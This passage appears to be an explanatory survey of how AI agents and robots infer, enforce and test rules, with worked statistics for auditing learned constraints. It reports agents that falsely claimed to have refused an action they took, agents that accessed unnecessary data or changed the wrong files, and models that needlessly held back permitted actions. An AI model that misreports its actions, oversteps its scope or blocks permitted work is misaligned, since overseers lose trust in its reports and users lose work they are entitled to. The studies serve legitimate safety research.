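If the rug's owner replies, "Keep off it when your wheels are wet", a language-model agent can store the sentence and apply it to later tasks. Such agents now send emails, edit files and plan robots' movements, and they can write rules as well as read them.

This makes the plausible set much harder to handle. With four patches, the learner could list all 16 hypotheses, but it can't list every sentence that might be the rule. It considers only the candidates that the model proposes, which may not include the true rule. A wrong rule can also affect later tasks, because the agent may consult its stored rules on every one.

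Giving an agent a written rule doesn't ensure that it complies. *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of simple experiments. In one task, the agent must select the thermometer before the object it will measure, and the wrong order can end the episode at once. Agents broke the ordering rules in 70 per cent of episodes, both with and without the rules in their instructions. When a program removed the forbidden actions from the agent's options, the rate fell to 0. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the violation rate was 40 per cent without the rules, 39 per cent with written rules and 1 per cent with enforced rules.

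### Turning failures into an executable rule

MetaAct, the method Zhao and colleagues propose, writes these enforced rules from the agent's own experience, for one type of task at a time:

1. Show a language model logged episodes that failed and others that succeeded.
2. Have the model choose from a menu of six kinds of rule, such as "A must come before B" or "don't repeat an action that changed nothing", and fill in the details from the task's goal.
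3. Compile the result into a guard, a small program that allows or blocks each action. The compiler rejects combinations that don't fit together.
4. Replay the logged episodes and count the actions the guard would have blocked.
5. Accept the rule if it meets the three conditions below. If it doesn't, show the model which useful actions the guard blocked and which wasted steps it missed, and let it try again, for at most three rounds. Each round also tests the new rules combined with the best earlier ones.
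6. Use the accepted guard in later episodes. When it blocks an action, it shows the agent a message explaining the rule.

The conditions are

$$\text{cov}\ge 0.3, \qquad \text{eff}\le 0.15, \qquad \text{ok}\le 0.10 .$$

Here cov is the share of failed episodes in which the guard would have blocked at least one action. The second quantity, eff, is the share of useful actions the guard would have blocked in successful episodes and in failed episodes with a high enough partial score. An action is useful if it changed what the agent observed. The third, ok, is the share of actions the guard would have blocked in successful episodes alone. A guard that blocks everything catches every failure but fails the conditions on eff and ok.

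The model needs successful episodes as well as failures. When Zhao and colleagues gave it only failures from WebShop, its candidate rule wrongly interfered with 61.4 per cent of the successful episodes.

Replay takes little effort and risks no new violations, but it can test a rule only against what the agent has already done. A rule that forbids r would pass if no logged episode had crossed r, even if r is permitted. The evidence can also be sparse. Candidate rules in ScienceWorld were based on a median of two recorded failures, and with two failures, a guard reaches a coverage of 0.5 by blocking one action in one of them.

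### What the replay test prevents

Zhao and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time in ScienceWorld. The violation rates and scores are averages over three seeds.

| Version | Coverage of failures | Harmful blocking | Episodes with a violation | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.211 | 0 | 16.7% | 50.8 |
| Without successful episodes for contrast | 0.189 | 0 | 22.9% | 47.6 |
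| Without examples of what a rejected rule got wrong | 0.211 | 0 | 22.9% | 50.7 |
| Without combining rules | 0.189 | 0 | 29.2% | 47.4 |
| Without the replay test | 0.433 | 0.069 | 22.9% | 48.4 |

Without the replay test, coverage more than doubled, but some of the increase came from rules that also blocked correct actions, and the score fell. The full method had a harmful blocking rate of zero, but in another test on held-out episodes, the rate was 6.5 per cent for accepted rules and 23.1 per cent for rejected ones.

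Zhao and colleagues counted violations with the learned guard itself, so a violation rate of 0 shows only that the agent obeyed the learned rule, which may be wrong. The task score is a more independent check. Enforced rules based on observed failures raised it by 10.1 points in ScienceWorld and 8.0 in WebShop, while written rules based on the same failures made almost no difference in ScienceWorld.

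In the paper's main comparison, MetaAct scored even higher on ScienceWorld, with 62.1 against 54.6 for the best alternative. The higher score probably comes from a favourable seed, because MetaAct's 6.8-point lead over hand-written rules there matches the largest lead in a separate three-seed comparison, where the average lead was only 0.7. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, MetaAct equalled the best success rate without producing any rules, so enforced constraints can't explain that result.

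The fixed menu makes the open-ended set of hypotheses manageable, but MetaAct produced rules for only 10 of ScienceWorld's 30 task types. Of the rejected rules, 71 per cent blocked nothing in the recorded failures. The model had described a problem in words, then written a rule that never applied to it. Adding a kind of rule aimed at a common failure didn't increase the number of task types covered.

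The model also inferred different rules from the same evidence. It chose the same kinds of rule in all three runs for only 2 of 20 task types, although the compiled guards agreed on 86 per cent of individual decisions. The other 14 per cent, where the hypotheses disagree, would be natural questions for an expert, but MetaAct doesn't use them as queries.

Rules that are harmless separately can be too strict together. In a stress test by Zhao and colleagues, the guards blocked 35 per cent of actions when they applied only a task's own rules, and 51 per cent when they applied many rules with overlapping scopes together. MetaAct has a monitor that is meant to retire unhelpful rules after four uses, but only 2 of the 23 ScienceWorld rules were used that often, so the monitor did not affect the results. As with a robot's mistaken warnings, when a guard blocks a permitted action, the agent gets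 no evidence that the action was permitted.

### A planner that extends its own rulebook

In *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) store rules as sentences in a library called the Constraint Space. Their robot handles objects on a table, and which rules are relevant depends on the other objects there. For example, when told to put a roll of tape on a shelf, the robot first moved a nearby pair of scissors out of the way.

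A small model selects the rules that apply to the task and scene, and a larger one, GPT-5.5, writes a plan. A third model, the Safety Inspector, checks the plan against the camera image. If the plan is unsafe, the Inspector proposes a corrected plan and a complete new set of rules, keeping those that apply, removing those that don't and adding any that are missing. The planner gets the new rules and writes another plan, which the Inspector also checks. The robot never carries out the Inspector's plan directly. After three failed inspections, it calls a person.

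GPT-5.5 also reviews the Inspector's corrections before the system learns from them. An approved correction leads to three updates:

- The rule selector learns to choose the rules in the corrected set and to leave out the ones the Inspector removed.
- The Inspector learns from its own approved corrections. If a plan needed two rounds of correction, it learns to give the second correction straight away.
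- Any new rules go into the library.

The Inspector matters because the selector misses most of the relevant rules. On 150 unfamiliar combinations of task and scene, the selector found 37 per cent of the applicable rules, and 40 per cent of the rules it chose were applicable. The best of three Inspectors judged 97.7 per cent of plans correctly. When it correctly rejected a plan, its full correction matched the expected one 67 per cent of the time.

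Wu and colleagues then ran the whole system on 50 scenes in five groups of ten, updating it after each group. A person checked whether the final plans were safe and completed the task.

| Scenes already learned from | Applicable rules found | Plans that passed human review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30% |
| 10 | 21% | 40% |
| 20 | 46% | 20% |
| 30 | 44% | 20% |
| 40 | 23% | 50% |

These results don't establish that the system improved. Each percentage for plans covers only ten scenes, so the rise from 30 to 50 per cent means that two more plans passed. If the true pass rate were constant at the overall average of 32 per cent, five or more of ten plans would pass about 19 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues attribute the uneven results to differences in the scenes' difficulty.

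### When a model checks a model

In both systems a model writes the rules, but the rules are tested against different evidence. MetaAct replays episodes whose outcomes came from the environment, so a rule that blocks what worked will fail even if it sounds plausible. In Wu and colleagues' system, one model proposes a rule and another approves it. People judged the final plans in the experiment, but their judgments weren't used to choose which rules entered the library.

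The reviewer's approval is weak evidence that a correction is right if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the Inspector. Suppose 100 of 1,000 corrections are wrong, and the reviewer approves 90 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones. It then approves 810 good corrections and 20 bad ones, so 2.4 per cent of the approved corrections are wrong. If it instead shares the Inspector's mistake in 50 of the bad cases, and approves all of those and 20 per cent of the other 50, it approves 60 bad corrections, and 6.9 per cent of the approved corrections are wrong.

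The risk is greater because GPT-5.5 describes the scene, writes the plan and reviews the correction. If it misses a hazard, it may reject a correction that the Inspector got right. The library also has no step for deleting a rule. The selector can learn to ignore a bad rule, but only if the Inspector later removes it from a plan's rules.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence in *OverAct* that having a model reason about its own actions can make it open more unnecessary data sources. They gave agents requests such as "check my balance" and counted the sources each agent opened beyond those required. On less specific requests, agents opened 2.28 times as many sources as necessary. This rose to 2.42 when they first had to justify each planned step from the user's words, but fell to 1.74 when they had to remove unnecessary steps instead, and to 1.68 when they had to do both.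 Self-review can therefore help when agents have to remove steps, but here it also reduced the share of necessary sources they opened from 94 to 89 per cent.

An agent's report of what it did can also be false. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 115 runs (2.6 per cent of those they analysed) in which an agent took an action it should have abstained from and then claimed to have refused. A system that learned from such reports would record violations as compliance, so it needs to check the action log.

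### How often agents ask

The user can provide feedback that doesn't come from a model, but only if the agent asks. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios in which an agent could act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. For instance, if a user asks the agent to clean up generated files, moving a thumbnail to the bin fits the request, but deleting it permanently may need permission. Three computer-science students supplied the reference answers.

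*SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) uses workplace cases in which the available evidence is enough to determine whether the agent may proceed. Liu and colleagues instead had 17 models carry out tasks, some of which contained a fault that should have made the agent stop or ask.

| Study | Went ahead when it should have stopped or asked | Stopped or asked needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Pochampally, judging a proposed action | 20–59%, depending on the model | 19–29% |
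| Serdar and Mertayak, judging a proposed action | 1.0% | 28.1% |
| Liu and colleagues, carrying out the task | 22% | not measured separately |

In another 18 per cent of Liu and colleagues' runs, the agent held back but didn't tell the user that anything was wrong.

The first two studies report sharply different results on missed questions, probably because they used different cases. Serdar and Mertayak based many of their cases on well-known incidents, and models judged these correctly 98.5 per cent of the time. When a case resembled a famous incident but the evidence showed that the action was permitted, accuracy fell to 63.8 per cent. In one example, 24 of 30 model set-ups held back a debt notice although its legal basis, the person's eligibility and due process had all been confirmed. Models seem to respond more to how dangerous a case looks than to whether the action is permitted.

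Judging a proposed action may also make models look more careful than they are. When Pochampally gave them 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with tools, every model asked less often, although they could always ask. One model's rate of asking fell from 47.5 per cent to 4.2 per cent. The cause is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways, including whether the model saw a proposed action.

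Vague instructions produce many of the violations. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents instructions of varying clarity, some of which referred only to "the old one" when several objects matched. In 56 to 68 per cent of the runs in which the agents acted, they changed the wrong object or did more than necessary. The usual confirmation prompts were off, so only the agents' own judgement could prevent a mistake.

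### Whether the questions and answers help

Agents often fail to ask about missing requirements, and when they do ask, they often choose the wrong question. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), simulated users left out some of their requirements when asking for information. GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0 per cent of these cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 per cent, while no other model exceeded 5 per cent. Of all 609 questions, only 24 per cent concerned something the user had left out, while 53 per cent concerned something the user had already said and the rest were irrelevant. *iPrefBench* (2026) found that agents operating phones phrased their questions well but often failed to notice that they needed to ask.

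In tests by Li, Wu and Meng (2026, *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*), models prompted to ask more questions either asked about every request or asked vague questions. The paper's training method rewards a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed reference model assigns to the correct answer, which is close to rewarding information gain. The agent trained in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6 per cent of unclear instructions and judged correctly whether to ask 84 per cent of the time. Both studies concern missing information, so the gains may not carry over to questions about permission.

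The user's approval may also be weak evidence. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), only 47.7 per cent of the software practitioners surveyed believed that they read permission requests carefully. Suppose a user reads half of all requests, judges those correctly and approves the rest unread. An approval then only doubles the odds that an action is permitted. For p1, it would raise the probability from 1/3 to 1/2, the same increase as from one crossing that draws no objection from a supervisor who notices half of all violations.

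Approval also works less well when it doesn't answer the agent's question. When Pochampally replied to every question with the same approval, agents went ahead after 97.5 per cent of simple permission requests but only 33.3 per cent of questions about timing. Three of the models followed explicit written policies almost perfectly, with balanced accuracy between 97.3 and 100 per cent. The violation rate in ScienceWorld was 70 per cent, but Zhao and colleagues' agents had to apply their rules throughout a longer task, whereas most of Pochampally's tests put the policy next to a single decision. An agent that stores a user's answer should therefore check that answer again before each action it covers, or enforce it with a guard.

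The agent should also record the user's answer no more broadly than the user gave it. When Zhang and colleagues gave agents a list of permitted tools that included some the task didn't need, the number of unnecessary calls grew roughly in proportion to the number of extra tools. If a user lets the agent move one thumbnail to the bin and the agent records permission to delete generated files, it will probably use the wider permission.

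## Checking the result and deciding when to stop

An agent that has recorded permission to delete all generated files will pass any test that involves only moving the thumbnail. The mistake appears only in tests that cover what the new rule allows and the old one didn't. Before an agent acts on a relaxed constraint, its designer should therefore:

1. Freeze the new constraint and list the places and actions that it newly permits.
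2. Ask an expert about a random sample of these, with extra questions near the new boundary.
3. Ask about other places at random, including some on which all the hypotheses agree.
4. Run the new policy where violations do no harm, and count the runs that contain one.
5. Decide beforehand which results would cancel the relaxation.

### Counting the two errors separately

Suppose a map has 10,000 patches, of which 1,000 are forbidden, and the new constraint classifies 9,900 of them correctly.

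| Patches | Number | Errors | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted, away from the boundary | 8,600 | 10 wrongly forbidden | 0.1% |
| Permitted, next to the boundary | 400 | 30 wrongly forbidden | 7.5% |
| Forbidden, next to the boundary | 200 | 60 wrongly allowed | 30% |
| Forbidden, further inside | 800 | none | 0% |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

The inferred constraint is 99 per cent accurate overall, but it allows 430 patches next to the boundary, 60 of which are actually forbidden. If the agent finds a shortcut across five of the 430 and the errors are scattered at random among them, it has a 53 per cent chance of entering at least one forbidden patch.

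Fifty test questions spread over the whole map have a 74 per cent chance of missing all 60 wrongly allowed patches. If all fifty are about the 430 patches, that chance is below 0.1 per cent.

The designer should also weight each wrongly allowed patch by how often the new policy would enter it. The new policy never enters a wrongly forbidden patch, so the designer can instead estimate how often the agent would have used that patch and how many steps the detour adds.

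A test that counts only violations will miss states that the inferred constraint wrongly forbids. In the test grid of *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, the method correctly marked the water tiles as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary tiles that neither expert had visited. An agent that obeyed this constraint would never enter the water, so the test would count no violations and the error on the ordinary tiles would go unnoticed.

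### Overlap with the true constraint

Researchers who know the true constraint can measure how much of it the learner has recovered. The overlap score in Yue and colleagues' gridworld tests is called weighted generalized intersection over union (WGIoU). It builds on a simpler score, intersection over union, which divides the number of cells that two sets share by the number that belong to at least one of them:

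$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|X\cap Y|}{|X\cup Y|} .$$

In the running example, suppose the rules really forbid q, p1 and r, but the learner returns q and p2. The two sets share one patch out of four, so the score is 0.25. The learned constraint still explains the expert's route, because it blocks both shorter routes and leaves the 12-step route open. The agent would earn the same reward as the expert on that trip and commit no violations, but on the earlier task with a 6-step route across p1, it would enter the forbidden patch.

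Intersection over union is 0 for any two regions that don't overlap, however close they are. A generalized version lowers the score when the regions are far apart, by subtracting the share of the smallest convex area around both that neither region covers. WGIoU also allows for costs of different sizes. It first divides all costs by the smallest positive cost in either function, so that every positive cost is at least 1. With ĉ and c as the rescaled learned and true costs, the score for functions that overlap somewhere is

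$$\text{WGIoU}=\frac{\sum \hat c\,c}{\sum \max(\hat c,\;c,\;\hat c\,c)} ,$$

where both sums run over all state-action pairs. (The printed formula puts the total of the products inside the maximum, which would keep even a perfect match well below 1.) A pair with a cost in both functions adds the same amount to the top and the bottom, while a pair with a cost in only one adds to the bottom alone. If the functions don't overlap at all, the score is negative and approaches −1 as the total cost grows.

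When some costs are large, this score can be high even if the learner makes errors. If both functions give q a cost of 10 and every other forbidden patch a cost of 1, the score in the example rises from 0.25 to 100/103, or about 0.97, although the learner still wrongly allows p1 and r.

The score also doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error. If the rules forbid only q and p1, and all costs are 1, a learner that forbids q alone scores 0.5, and so does one that forbids all four patches. The first would let the agent cross p1, while the second would only make it take some detours. So even when researchers know the true constraint, they need to count the two kinds of error separately.

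### Audit questions

The answers a learner has already collected are a biased test of the constraint, because the learner chose the questions for their difficulty. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Active Testing* that test cases chosen because the model is uncertain about them will probably make its error rate look too high, since they tend to be harder than average.

The bias can also go the other way. In *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime*, Kottke, Schellinger and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on 30 labels from a simple simulated task. They estimated its accuracy by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on some of the labels and tests on the rest. The estimate was much too low when the labels came from near the boundary and tended to be too high when they came from far away. None of the existing approaches they evaluated gave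 reliable estimates during learning, even on a very simple dataset.

The remedy is to draw some questions at random and keep the answers out of the learner's data. These audit questions should include places where all the hypotheses agree, such as q, because the learner's own rule for choosing questions favours places where they disagree. If the hypotheses are all wrong at 5 per cent of the places where they agree, 20 questions drawn at random from those places have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one error, and 59 have a 95 per cent chance. Once the designer uses an answer to correct the constraint, that answer becomes training data, so the next audit needs new questions.

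If expert time is short, the designer can ask more often about suspicious places and correct for it afterwards. Kossen and colleagues multiply the error on the m-th of M questions, drawn from N places, by

$$v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right),$$

where q_m is the probability with which the designer selected that place. With 1,000 places and 50 questions, a first question that was four times as likely as under uniform sampling gets a weight of 0.29, and one that was a quarter as likely gets 3.85. The weighted average error is then unbiased.

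This correction works only if every place has some chance of being selected. A rule that always picks the most disputed place gives the others no chance, and no weighting can make up for that. Kossen and colleagues also advise against using the tested model to choose the questions, because comparing its predictions with themselves can't reveal any disagreement. The predictions of a different kind of model are more likely to differ where the constraint is wrong. Training data don't always need the correction. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021), which introduced these weights, found that the bias can even help when a large neural network learns from few labels.

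### Why adaptive questions need wider intervals

Suppose a learner calculates an ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval after each of ten equal batches of answers and stops as soon as the interval excludes the constraint's limit. If the true value lies exactly on the limit, each interval has a 5 per cent chance of excluding the limit, but there is about a 19 per cent chance that at least one of the ten will. The learner then stops, so later answers can't correct the mistake. A learner that uses earlier answers to choose its next question has a similar problem, because an unlucky early result can lead it to stop testing an option.

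Lindner and colleagues therefore use two kinds of interval. Both extend to each side of the estimate by a multiplier m times the option's uncertainty. If the learner fixes its questions in advance, the multiplier is

$$m_{\text{fixed}}=\sqrt{2\log\frac{|\mathcal X|}{\delta}} ,$$

where |𝒳| is the number of options and δ the permitted probability of error. If each question may depend on earlier answers, it is

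$$m_{\text{adaptive}}=\sqrt{d\,\log\frac{1+tL^2/\lambda}{\delta}}+\sqrt{\lambda}\,S .$$

Here d is the number of features, t the number of answers so far, and λ a constant that stabilises the estimate. L and S limit the lengths of the feature vectors and of the unknown constraint vector. (The paper's notation takes the square root of each multiplier a second time, which would make the intervals too narrow.)

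With 100 options, ten features, 1,000 answers, δ = 0.05 and the other constants equal to 1, the multiplier is 3.9 for the fixed kind of interval and about 11 for the adaptive kind. An adaptive learner would need nearly eight times as many answers to get an interval of the same width, unless it chooses its questions well enough to make up the difference. But its intervals are valid at every step simultaneously, so it can check after each answer whether to stop. ACOL uses the fixed kind, so it has to finish each round before checking.

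The manually tuned intervals in the synthetic tests used a multiplier of only 0.5, but they still extended about ten standard errors to each side because the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05. With a noise level of 1, they would extend half a standard error to each side and miss an option's true value about 62 per cent of the time. A designer who reuses a tuned interval therefore has to check it against the noise in the new task.

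### What 300 runs without a violation show

Suppose the new policy completes 300 independent test runs without a violation. If it had a probability p of breaking the rule in each run, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper bound:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099 .$$

The violation rate could therefore still be about 1 per cent per run, or one violation every two days on average for a robot that makes 50 trips a day. Reducing the bound to 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 runs without a violation. A single violation in the 300 runs would raise the bound from about 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

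The calculation counts whole runs because the steps within a run depend on each other. *ILCL* (2025), which infers constraints on the order and timing of events, also counts a run as a violation if any step breaks the true rule. It tests each learned policy on 1,000 runs with varied starting conditions and tests the learned constraints in new environments.

Runs may also depend on each other. If the 300 runs took place on 30 days, and all ten runs on a given day would succeed or fail together, there are only 30 independent tests and the bound rises to 9.5 per cent. Even if all 300 runs are independent, the bound doubles from about 1 to about 2 per cent if observers notice only half of the runs with violations.

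The runs must all test the same version of the policy. A policy with a 1 per cent violation rate has a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 clean runs. If the designer changes the policy after each failed test and starts again, but none of the changes helps, the chance of passing within ten attempts is about 40 per cent. The designer should therefore report the failed attempts along with the successful one.

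The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. Three hundred daytime runs provide no evidence about whether the agent may cross p1 at night.

### Rules for ending the questions

A learner can stop asking for several reasons, and they justify different claims.

| Stop when | What the designer can claim | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| every interval is narrower than a threshold, as in BEAR | the inferred costs are close to costs that explain the expert, at the stated confidence | whether the rules forbid more than the expert's behaviour reveals |
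| no undecided option could be better, as in ACOL | the chosen option is the best permitted one for this reward, with probability at least 1 − δ | options that would matter under another reward |
| another question would cost more than it saves | one more question isn't worth asking, according to the learner's current beliefs | whether those beliefs are right |
| the budget runs out | only what the evidence has certified so far | everything still undecided |

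A threshold on width is the most demanding rule if it covers the whole environment, because it then requires answers even about places the agent will never use. It is also only as reliable as the model that calculates the widths. Kottke and colleagues describe how a learner that asks only where it is uncertain can leave some regions unexplored while its classifier appears very confident.

A learner that compares costs one question at a time may stop asking too early. Suppose a 6-step route crosses both p1 and r, and the alternative is the 10-step detour. If the agent may not risk a violation, an answer about either patch alone is worth nothing, because the other patch still blocks the route. But both patches are permitted with probability 1/6, and the route would then save 4 steps, so the two answers together save an average of 2/3 of a step per trip. The learner can ask about p1 first and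 about r only if p1 is permitted, which takes 4/3 questions on average. Asking is therefore worthwhile even for a single trip if each question costs less than half a step.

The comparison also requires an estimate of the loss that the remaining errors will cause. Kottke and colleagues note that calculating this loss requires a reliable estimate of the classifier's performance. A random audit can provide one.

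A learner that exhausts its budget should stop asking, but it should not relax the constraint. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a learner with a limited budget should recommend the best option that is certainly permitted, which excludes any option that is still undecided.

### When to become cautious again

An answer that contradicts every hypothesis is a clear warning, since either the answer is wrong or the true rule is missing from the set. More violations than the tests allowed for are also a clear warning. For example, if the true rate were 1 per cent per run, four or more violations in 100 runs would happen only about 2 per cent of the time. If a violation could injure someone, the first one should be enough reason to restore the old constraint.

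Checking for unfamiliar inputs can reveal a problem before anything goes wrong. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) adds a familiarity check to robots that act on camera images and spoken or written instructions. The check uses the posterior variance of a Gaussian process to compare the policy's internal representation of a new observation with those from its training demonstrations, giving a score near 0 for observations like those in training and near 1 for very different ones. Separate scores for the camera, the instruction and the robot's state show which input is unfamiliar, and a combined score can detect familiar inputs in an unfamiliar combination.

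The method chose which tasks to hand to a stronger policy as well as or better than a measure of disagreement between two separately trained policies, and it took as little as a fiftieth of the time to calculate. But a score could do well on the standard benchmark mainly by recognising which tasks the demonstrations had covered. Keller and colleagues had to alter the inputs deliberately to test whether a score could identify risky situations within a task. A designer who wants to rely on such a score as a warning should do the same, for example by moving the camera or rewording the instruction.

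Keller and colleagues also stress that an unfamiliar situation won't necessarily lead to failure, so a high score is a reason to slow down or ask but doesn't prove that something is forbidden. A low score doesn't prove that something is permitted either. If someone closes p1 overnight without putting up a sign, p1 will look as familiar as it did the day before.
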